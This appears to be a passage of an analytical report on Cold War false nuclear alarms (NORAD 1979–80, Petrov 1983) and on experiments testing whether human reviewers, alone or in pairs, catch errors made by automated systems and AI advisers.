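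A telephone call also helped in June, because SAC reached people at NORAD who had not seen the false missiles. The fault was in the equipment that sent messages out of NORAD, while NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed an attack. On 9 November, however, the false attack was on NORAD's own display, and for about the first minute its staff might well have confirmed it.

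| | 9 November 1979 | 3 and 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false data entered | NORAD's warning display system | Equipment preparing NORAD's outgoing messages |
| NORAD's own screen | Mass attack | No attack |
| Screens at the other posts | The same attack | Different, changing numbers |
| Did the picture make sense? | Yes, at first sight | No |
| Direct sensor feeds | No attack | No attack |

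Of the three clues, only the lack of any sign of attack from the sensors was available both times. The other two appeared because the faulty chip sent implausible numbers that differed between posts. If it had sent every post the same plausible number, officers would have had only the direct sensor feeds and whatever NORAD told them by telephone to rely on.

The disagreement between command posts in June was also a lucky accident. Their numbers differed because the chip was failing at random, not because anyone had designed the network to show different posts different versions of NORAD's analysis. The disagreement showed that something was wrong with the messages, but the officers needed the sensors to tell whether missiles were coming.

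### Engines first, answers later

On both June days, SAC's crews were starting their engines before anyone had formally determined whether the warning was real. The instructions at the time required the SAC duty officer to alert the bombers and refueling tankers on any indication of a missile attack, so one person could do this based on one display.

In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum of 13 June, Brown (1980) explained to Carter why bomber crews had started their engines. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air all the time. Better warning allowed them to stay on the ground, but only if their crews reacted to every warning immediately, because a submarine missile could arrive within minutes. Brown added that crews often practiced starting their engines and that doing so was not the beginning of a retaliatory attack. Hart and Goldwater also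 thought the step prudent, because senior civilian and military leaders would have to make many more decisions before a nuclear strike.

This is a reasonable defense of a low threshold for a reversible act, but it means that the officers' skepticism had no influence on that act. Such a procedure works the same way however many officers doubt the screen. The same fault had caused a false warning on 3 June, and SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft on 6 June. The alert lasted thirteen minutes longer than the conference that dismissed the warning.

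The recorded precautions also differed between the two episodes. In November the fighters and the president's command aircraft took off, and by Brown's account the bomber crews did nothing. In June the bomber crews started their engines, but no fighters took off. The president's command aircraft taxied into position on 3 June, where a watch officer held it because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and it did not move on 6 June. Brown had promised after November to review the procedures for launching fighters and command aircraft, which may explain part of the difference.

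### The repairs and what they changed

NORAD knew before November 1979 that testing software on a live warning system was dangerous. Its officers told Hart that they had recommended a separate test computer and that their superiors had refused it for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility outside the mountain, which GAO says cost $16 million. In the meantime, Brown assured Carter that the error could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating the test and warning everyone concerned.

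Test data entered the system as real twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a radar site that was not yet operational treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, someone set a switch to the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia, and test data went out as real. Both faults came through routes other than the one Brown had closed, which shows how hard it was to close them all.

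All users, however, had received 72 hours' notice of the second test, lights in NORAD's command post indicated that a test was under way, and a voice line linked the users throughout. They recognized the problem immediately, and no forces reacted. The officers had the advantage of knowing, from sources other than the warning display, that someone was running a test.

Some of the further repairs made after June 1980 gave officers new ways to check one source of information against another. NORAD added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it. It also installed a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. Until then NORAD had had no way of knowing what they were seeing, which must have made the first telephone calls on 3 June confusing. The routine line-check message no longer looked like an attack warning with zeros in it, and an alarm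 would sound at NORAD if a message with real missile counts went out. The command posts also kept a secure telephone connection, called Voice Tell, open at all times so that one post could quickly tell the others that a display was false.

The most important repair for independent judgment was a change to SAC's instructions. Hart and Goldwater report that, under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds from the sensors before alerting the bombers. In Budura's slightly different account, SAC would wait for either a sufficient statement of confidence from NORAD or direct data from the satellites or PAVE PAWS. The difference matters because a required comparison would have held the bombers back in a case like that of November 1979, while a rule that accepts NORAD's word depends on how carefully NORAD has checked its own display.

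As an emergency repair, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which avoided the faulty equipment. Brown wrote that in this mode all the command centers would receive the same information. This was a sensible response to a broken chip, and it simplified conference calls because people would no longer be arguing from different numbers. But those differences had been one of the three clues in June. If the backup computer had developed a fault of its own, every post might have seen the same wrong number, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The loss was tolerable because the posts could still check that number against their direct feeds. It would have been far more serious in a network where everyone had only the NORAD picture.

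### Brown's confidence and his critics

After the November 1979 false warning, Brown told Carter that the people involved had shown good judgment and that the system had been designed to let human judgment override computer mistakes. On 7 June 1980, he wrote that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. He remained confident in people, however, and six days later wrote that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was no chance of an irretrievable act based on ambiguous computer information.

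Hart and Goldwater agreed with much of this. They blamed the machines rather than the people, and thought the United States had never been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO was more concerned, writing that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Marshall Shulman, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, complained in a memorandum, later published by the National Security Archive, that such alerts were not rare and that people had become complacent about them.

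Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the real fault lay in how they had designed and run the system. The record supports him. A failing chip could put an attack on SAC's screen only because the line-check message had the form of an attack warning and no program compared outgoing messages with the data behind them. GAO similarly attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. The rejection of NORAD's request for a test computer also looks like an organizational failure.

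Sagan also argues that the same faults could have ended worse, for example if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if there had been a serious political crisis. Any single fault in peacetime is not very likely to coincide with a missile test. If each of the 78 possibly threatening detections in 1979 took ten minutes to settle, a computer fault at a random moment would have about a 1 in 700 chance of coinciding with one. The risk would be higher in a crisis, because both sides would be moving forces and officers would be readier to believe what they saw. June 1980 is only a weak test of this. Officers rejected the warnings even though relations had deteriorated badly since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the previous December, but the warnings were obviously nonsensical.

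Bruce Blair, who wrote a book on accidental nuclear war, worried more about time. In the late 1970s, war plans began to include the option of launching American missiles while an attack was still on its way. Blair argues that this weakened an older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. The timings from November 1979 lend some support to his concern. According to Gates, Brzezinski reckoned that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The conference took almost six minutes to dismiss the warning, and NORAD's formal assessment took eight. But Brown could fairly reply that officers had seen contradictions within the first minute, and that nobody had considered the threat serious enough to bring the president into the call.

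Brown's claim that people would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, goes well beyond what these incidents show. In all of them, the satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing, and officers could see this for themselves. Without the direct feeds on 9 November, SAC and the Pentagon would have seen the same orderly mass attack on their screens, and NORAD's staff could not at first tell that it was false. Some officers might have doubted it anyway, since relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time. But any additional officers would have had the same reason to be fooled.

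After 3 June, NORAD assigned a program to stop the error. The program failed three days later, but the duty officers recognized the same error within minutes. Unlike the wiring, they could notice that an attack made no sense, such as 220 missiles that had landed without exploding, even if nobody had listed that case in advance, and they could telephone someone to ask. They also had to decide which of two conflicting displays to believe. They took the sensors' silence as evidence against the computer, though they could have taken it as a sign that the sensors had failed.

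Direct feeds could also be wrong, as an incident five weeks before the November alarm had shown. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described a call at four in the morning on 3 October, after one of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile was heading for a point 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom thought the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a different call that would have included Brzezinski and Brown, which the officer had considered doing. Because the false report began with a sensor, checking that sensor's direct feed would only have repeated it. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar difficulty in 1983, when the warning came from the satellites themselves.

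Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether officers who were so good at dismissing stray data could have handled a real attack that began with such data. On 3 June, an "air of confusion" persisted at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were false. The senators also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every such situation. Their one firm recommendation on independence was that the command that decides whether the country is under attack should remain separate from the command that responds.

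## What did Stanislav Petrov's judgment add in 1983?

When American command posts displayed false attacks in 1979 and 1980, officers could check them against satellites, which had detected no launches. But on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported launches that had not happened. Of the four false alerts that a Cato Institute study examines, this is the only one in which satellites caused the error instead of exposing it. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite control center, still judged the warning false.

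### Five launches

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko ("Eye"), which the Soviet military had accepted for full service only the year before. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that they watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile's exhaust would stand out against the black of space. Each could do this for about six hours a day. Their images went to Serpukhov-15, a control center southwest of Moscow, where a computer scanned them for launches. Operators there also had an auxiliary view, partly in visible light.

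Most of what outsiders know about the night comes from Petrov's interviews, including those he gave to the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand*. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) summarizes Hoffman's account, in which a siren sounded shortly after midnight and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH." The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer then reported four more launches and changed its alert from "launch" to "missile strike."

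The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Operators looked for visual confirmation but found none. Petrov then told the higher command center that he considered the alarm false. He later told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realized nothing had happened.

Accounts differ on what Petrov passed upward. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that he took no action, and Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that he refused to pass on the alert. The BBC article first says that he did not report the launches to his superiors and later says that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. These versions are mostly consistent if the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically and Petrov then called to say that it was wrong. Podvig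 now thinks this is what happened. Forden and colleagues had already considered it possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors and could only tell them what he thought of it.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason was the small number of missiles. He had learned to expect an American attack to involve hundreds, and Forden quotes him as saying "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." A case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that he did not expect all the missiles in an attack to come from one base.

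He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely. This took some confidence in September 1983, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders had worried for years about an American first strike.

The system's record gave him another reason for doubt. Oko was new, and officers knew that it produced false alarms. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days.

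More unusually, he was suspicious because the computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that rating, and he doubted that one could pass them all under the conditions that night. An officer who knew less about the computer would probably have taken the rating as a reason to trust the warning. Petrov was an engineer by background and, according to Chatham House, had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

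The value of the visual check is less clear. Petrov told the BBC that a group of "satellite radar operators" had registered no missiles. He was probably referring to the people watching the auxiliary view, since the Oko satellites carried telescopes. But Chatham House reports that bad weather made visual verification impossible. Seeing no exhaust plume was evidence against a launch only if the operators had a clear view of the missile fields.

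Assuming the operators could see, their view was the closest thing Petrov had to a direct sensor feed. It came from the same satellites, so it was only partly independent, but it did not depend on what the computer classified as a launch. However, the rules required him to go by the computer, and the operators were only a support service.

Several accounts also mention the ground radars. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that they showed nothing unusual, and Korducki lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons. But the radars could detect warheads only once the warheads had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that this gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, the radars would therefore have detected nothing. Unless Petrov waited that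 long, the lack of radar confirmation would have been only weak evidence of a false alarm. Podvig does not include it among Petrov's reasons.

None of this made Petrov certain. Thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50.

### Sunlight on high clouds

Forden and colleagues traced the likely cause by working out where one satellite, Cosmos 1382, was when the alarm sounded. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have pointed almost exactly at the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected much more of it toward the sensor. This light looked like a missile's hot exhaust to the infrared sensor. As different clouds began to reflect the sun, the computer counted more launches.

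The designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle partly to prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight, because light reflected at that angle normally passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it. Light reflected from very high clouds passes through less air, so the angle didn't prevent this false alarm and helped to cause it.

Forden and colleagues call their explanation a guess, since they inferred the clouds from the geometry. Their explanation agrees with the official investigation, which Podvig says reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. It is harder to reconcile with Chatham House's report that Petrov checked other satellites and their readings matched, because a satellite looking from a different direction should not have received the same reflection. Either this part of the story is wrong, or the other satellites were close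 enough in angle to be dazzled as well.

The next year the Soviet Union stationed an early-warning satellite over the Atlantic, which gave it a second view of the missile fields from a very different angle. At least one of the two views should have been free of reflections at any moment. A second officer at Petrov's console would have had only the same view as Petrov.

### Did he prevent a nuclear war?

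Physics Today says Petrov "averted nuclear war," and the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says he became known as the man who saved the world from one. The argument is that if he had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would probably have retaliated before the missiles were due to land.

Podvig objects that Petrov was far removed from any launch decision. At least three levels of assessment were above him: the command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. The alarm apparently went through all of them automatically, and so did Petrov's assessment. Only the General Staff could begin the launch procedure, and Podvig has found no evidence that it considered doing so.

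Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, several steps remained before a launch. Its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political and military leadership. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary, the Soviet leader, could not order a launch alone. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the people on the call agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which would enable the forces to launch but not order them to. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet soil.

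The Soviet Union had practical reasons for waiting. It had no radars close to the United States, so its leaders would have had very little time to act on a warning. They also expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike that they could still retaliate. In the early 1980s they began moving toward a faster response, launching missiles while an attack was still under way, but this too required detonations first.

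Other specialists describe Soviet practice differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that the Soviet command system was based on launch on warning, which means launching before any enemy warhead has landed. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, lists launch on warning as one of three types of nuclear strike that the Cold War produced. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles.

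Part of this disagreement is about what the Soviet Union could do and what it planned to do. Podvig accepts that launch on warning was technically possible but argues that leaders did not rely on it. His case is more convincing for 1983 because he sets out the steps between an alarm and a launch, which the popular version skips. But he also says that hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available, and it is impossible to infer from a procedure what frightened leaders would have done. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Podvig treated a launch caused by a false alarm as a serious risk of both countries' arsenals.

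An earlier incident supports his view that the higher levels could catch an error. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was demonstrating the system to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the procedure for retaliation.

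The army's center commanded both the radar units and the satellite unit, so in 1983 it could have checked Petrov's satellite data against its radars after some minutes. The levels above Petrov were therefore a better safeguard than three more officers looking at his screen. But a false alarm that got past them would still have done some damage. The preliminary command also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Issuing it on false information would have removed one barrier to launch and left the others in place.

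Podvig concludes that the usual account of the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" and that the higher levels would probably have recognized the alarm as false anyway. He still admires Petrov. The Soviet military was proud of its computerized warning system, and Podvig told Korducki that contradicting it in such a rigid hierarchy took "courage and guts." The call was also useful because the automatic alarm gave the higher centers the computer's conclusion, and Petrov added the opinion of someone who had checked the equipment, asked the visual operators and knew how the computer could go wrong.

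Russia's margin of safety may be smaller today. Since 2020, its nuclear doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" on a missile launch. But Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep adversaries guessing, and that the basic procedures have probably not changed.

### One officer without a veto

Petrov judged the alarm himself, outside any two-person rule. He did not need a second officer's agreement to call it false, and his disbelief could not block a launch order. The visual operators gave him information but had no say in the decision. The incident is therefore evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, but it does not show that a second person will catch an error the first one misses.

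A two-person rule might have helped or hurt, depending on what the two officers had to agree on. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right and one of them had been sitting beside him, Petrov's doubt would have blocked confirmation of an attack under a rule that required both to confirm it, but his colleague could have kept him from declaring the alarm false under a rule that required both to agree on that.

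Petrov's view of his colleagues implies that θ, the share of officers in the earlier formula who would accept this alarm, was high, and that the Soviet Union was lucky he was on duty. According to Chatham House, he was filling in for a sick colleague. Podvig's account suggests a lower θ, because operators generally knew that the warning system was unreliable and interpreted its signals accordingly. It is hard to know which view is right, because nobody tested other officers with the same alarm.

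### If the screen had shown hundreds

Petrov compared the warning with what he expected a real attack to look like. This let him doubt the satellites without a second set of sensors, but it worked only because the false attack was smaller than he expected.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose an officer thinks a warning is equally likely to be real or false before he looks at the number of missiles. He believes that 99% of real attacks would show hundreds of missiles and 1% only a handful, while 90% of false alarms show a handful and 10% show hundreds. If he then sees five missiles, the chance that the attack is real falls from 50% to about 1%. If he sees hundreds, it rises to about 91%. His expectation that a real attack would be large therefore helps him reject a false alarm showing five missiles, but it would lead him to believe one showing hundreds.

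A false alarm can look like the attack an officer expects. In November 1979, test data that reached NORAD's screens showed a large, orderly attack of the kind Petrov had learned to expect. A system that generates plausible pictures of an attack could match an officer's expectations more often than the cloud reflections that caused the 1983 alarm.

A second officer might not have helped with this. Officers in the same service learn the same doctrine, so their training can lead both to the same error, as can the screen they share.

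Expectations can also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack or mistake a harmless event for one. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared a strike aimed at destroying their command system, which might have begun with only a few missiles. When Norway launched a large research rocket in January 1995, Russian radar technicians thought, according to Forden, that it resembled a single American missile sent to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars, which could have been the start of a war.

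### The alarms that nobody hears about

In the best-known false alarms, from 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers recognized the error. These cases are a poor sample for judging how reliable human judgment is, because a failure might have left few people alive to record it. If every officer who wrongly confirmed an attack had started a nuclear war, the surviving record would contain only successes, whether officers failed once in a thousand alarms or half the time.

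This argument is weaker if Podvig is right that other safeguards would have held in 1983. An officer who had wrongly confirmed the attack would then have survived, and so would any record of his mistake. But he would have had little reason to talk about it, and nobody would have given him a prize for a mistaken report that a higher command center quietly corrected. Even Petrov, who was right, received a reprimand for errors in his logbook and kept quiet for ten years, partly because he thought the failure shameful for the army. His prizes and the newspaper stories came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

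Podvig is fairly confident that historians know about the most serious Soviet incidents, although most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Historians could know about all of those incidents and still not know how often individual officers misjudged an alarm. Even a fair sample would have to be large to give a useful rate. Officers who wrongly accepted one false alarm in four would still have about a 6% chance of correctly rejecting ten in a row.

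In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, an order to go on combat alert. One center put its unit on alert, and the others recognized the order as a mistake. The failure rate was low, about 3%, but it comes from a single false order that may have been unusually easy to recognize, and the centers may have consulted one another before deciding.

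## Do two people catch a machine's errors better than one?

Histories of false alarms mostly record the cases that officers got right. In a laboratory, experimenters can plant a machine's errors and count how often people miss them, alone and in pairs. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier of the agency's Ames Research Center, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues published it in 2000 and found that a second person made no significant difference.

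### Ninety-six crews and an imperfect aid

The experimenters recruited 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the other 96 worked in 48 pairs. Each crew completed four simulated flights on a computer. The pilot used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

An automated aid announced these events and gave the crew instructions. It failed to announce six events that needed a response, and it gave six wrong instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it was an omission error, and following a wrong instruction although other information contradicted it was a commission error.

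The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right, so anyone who looked at the map and gauges could have caught all twelve failures. The direct sensor feeds gave command posts a similar check in 1980, although nobody had told the officers that the sensors were always right.

Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each type. They followed more than half of the wrong instructions even though a correct instrument was on the same screen.

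The second person may have helped even though Skitka found no significant difference between solo and paired crews. Skitka gives no separate averages for the two groups, but the spread of the scores indicates how large a difference the experiment could detect. With 48 crews of each kind, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about one error out of six. Suppose a student working alone makes the average number of errors, and a pair errs only when both partners err independently. The pair would then make about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85, and about 1.8 commission errors instead of 3.25. The experiment would probably have detected improvements that large, but it could easily have missed the effect of a partner who prevented one error in ten.

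It was also a rather weak test of a two-person rule, because only the pilot pressed the buttons and the student acting as copilot had no veto. The copilot shared responsibility for monitoring, but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's navigation and radio duties. The pilot could therefore follow a wrong instruction before the copilot noticed it.

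### Which training helped

Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Students told only that they *could* check the aid's instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors. Those told that they *must* check made 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters told a third group that they must check, explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described the two kinds of error that result. This group made 2.59 errors, significantly fewer than either of the others.

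Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, and it had no effect. None of the training reduced omission errors either. One possible reason is that people don't know when to look for an unannounced event, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check.

Two of Skitka's other experiments help explain why students did not look. In one, 80 students worked alone, half of them without the aid. Those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the six critical events, and those with it missed 2.44. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84. On average they underestimated the aid's reliability, but students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors.

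In the other experiment, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane with one bad engine. The computer indicated a fault in the first engine, but the gauges indicated one in the second. The experimenters told the students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and usually went with the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people commit commission errors because they fail to check other information, not because they see it and dismiss it. If this is also true of watch officers, how much a second officer helps depends largely on whether that officer looks at anything besides the machine's output.

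### Professional pilots

NASA Ames ran a companion study with professional pilots in a flight simulator, and the pilots made the same kinds of error. All of them flew in two-person crews, so the study shows that experienced crews can make these errors, but not how many a pilot would have made alone. Cymek and colleagues, whose own experiments come next, later cited it as evidence that teams had no obvious advantage, but a study without a solo group can't support that conclusion.

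Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate," because even her best-trained group obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a reduction of about a third from the ordinary training would be valuable in a warning center.

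### When each partner does less

Skitka did not record how often the students checked their instruments. Her pairs may have checked them as often as solo students did and been misled anyway, or each partner may have checked less often because of social loafing.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), directly measured how people checked an automated system. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room. The system gave 144 diagnoses, such as "temperature high," over about 48 minutes. Participants could verify each one by clicking on two pieces of raw data, while also ordering chemicals and changing coolant. The experiment varied, among other things, the instructions. Some participants were told that they alone were responsible for the checking, and others that they shared it with a partner at the next workstation.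 The partners could not talk or see each other's screens, and they expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team's performance.

Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner averaged 85 each. Teams averaged 125 when a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it, which was not significantly more than one person alone. The teams checked more at first, but the difference nearly disappeared as solo participants checked more and those with partners checked slightly less.

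These averages suggest that loafing removed roughly half of the improvement a second person could have brought. If two people each check 85 of 144 diagnoses and choose them independently, together they should cover about 119. The actual teams covered slightly more, so the partners were not neglecting the same diagnoses. If each partner had kept checking at the solo rate, the team would have covered about 137. The improvement that remained was too small to distinguish from chance with so few participants.

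The system in this experiment never failed, so nobody had an error to find. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two further experiments that did include failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

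A 25% drop in each person's detection rate can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person, even if the partners' misses are independent. For example, if a person working alone finds 80% of failures, each loafing partner finds 60%, and together they find 84%. An experiment would need to be large to distinguish 84% from 80%.

### A misleading display or a lack of effort

Social loafing and a shared misleading display can both leave a pair no better than one person, but they are different problems. Loafing concerns information that is available and that somebody fails to look at. A more attentive partner would have caught the error, which is why expecting individual feedback helped in Cymek's experiments. (Feedback is harder to arrange for an event as rare as a false nuclear attack.)

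When two people rely on the same misleading display, both can miss the error even if they are trying as hard as they can. Feedback may make them more diligent, but it doesn't give either of them new evidence to check the display against.

The two problems can also occur together. If each officer at the command posts of 1979 and 1980 had assumed that somebody else was checking the direct sensor feeds, the feeds would have been useless. All the participants in Skitka's and Cymek's experiments had a second source of this kind, so the experiments show how pairs can fail to use independent information. They provide much less evidence about pairs who have none.

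### One person and an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study each picture, and some of the identifying features were partly or completely hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

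People changed their answers 23% of the time. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. A moderate background in AI seems to have made people more willing to defer than a minimal or extensive one. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most.

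Switching may often have been sensible, because the advice was sometimes correct and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier pictures, in which participants could see for themselves whether the AI was right. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how persuasive bad advice was, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting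 for differences such as age and skill at the task.

This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that military training caused the difference. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Cadets were also no better than the public at accepting good advice, and both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials in which it contradicted them. In a warning center, rejecting correct advice could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack.

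Participants in both experiments worked alone, so the results measure how readily one person defers to AI, not how often two would defer to the same wrong advice. If cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and their errors are independent, both members of a pair will follow it about 0.7% of the time. If the same pictures fool every cadet, the figure will be 8.3%. Someone would have to calculate the error rate for each picture to find out where real pairs fall between those figures. Horowitz and Kahn collected about 90,000 identifications, which might be enough.

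### Do people who use the same AI make the same errors?

Among recent studies, *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether two people catch a machine's errors better than one. In two experiments at a teaching hospital in China, the researchers taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. They measured individual accuracy and common errors, meaning mistakes that several people in the same group shared. In the first experiment, some novices had AI help while training, some while diagnosing, some during both and some not at all.

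AI help during training made individuals more accurate, both with the AI and without it. But it was associated with more shared errors than AI help during the diagnoses, so combining several people's judgments helped less. In the second experiment, however, novices who had used AI on earlier diagnoses did better when they then worked without it, and they made fewer shared errors.

Shared AI therefore does not always make people's mistakes more alike, and the effect seems to depend on when they use it. But fewer shared errors do not necessarily mean more independent errors, because people who make fewer mistakes overall will usually share fewer of them too. The training-phase result is more worrying for a warning center, because two officers who learned from the same AI tutor might have similar blind spots even if they later sat at separate consoles with separate data.

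Giving the officers different AI systems might help less than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to now-superseded models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro describes the three models as effectively "a single oracle with noise" and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

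The correlation of 0.77 somewhat overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they worked independently. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that were hard to predict. But whatever its cause, the overlap is a problem for an officer who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

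Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the AI's, but both also moved toward the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear AI influence. This is weak evidence against such influence, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro did not know which forecasters had used AI.

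Other recent studies looked at people reviewing AI output individually. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that people working without it would have caught. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting these mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions about greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Their attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Two reviewers with different attitudes might therefore catch different mistakes, but officers selected and trained the same way may not differ much.

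People also tend to give too much weight to agreement between sources that share information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this tendency mathematically. In the model, an informative AI signal can worsen a person's decisions if they wrongly treat it as independent of what they already know. An officer might make this mistake twice, first by treating the AI's warning as independent of the sensor data behind it, and then by treating a colleague's agreement as independent of both.

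### Students and watch officers

The students in these experiments differ from watch officers in ways that could make officers either better or worse at catching a machine's errors. The students had only minutes of practice, and nobody would die if they pressed the wrong button. Officers know their equipment, have procedures for checking it, and can telephone another command post. The students were also doing several tasks at once, which is when Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation. An officer facing an apparent nuclear attack is likely to set other tasks aside.

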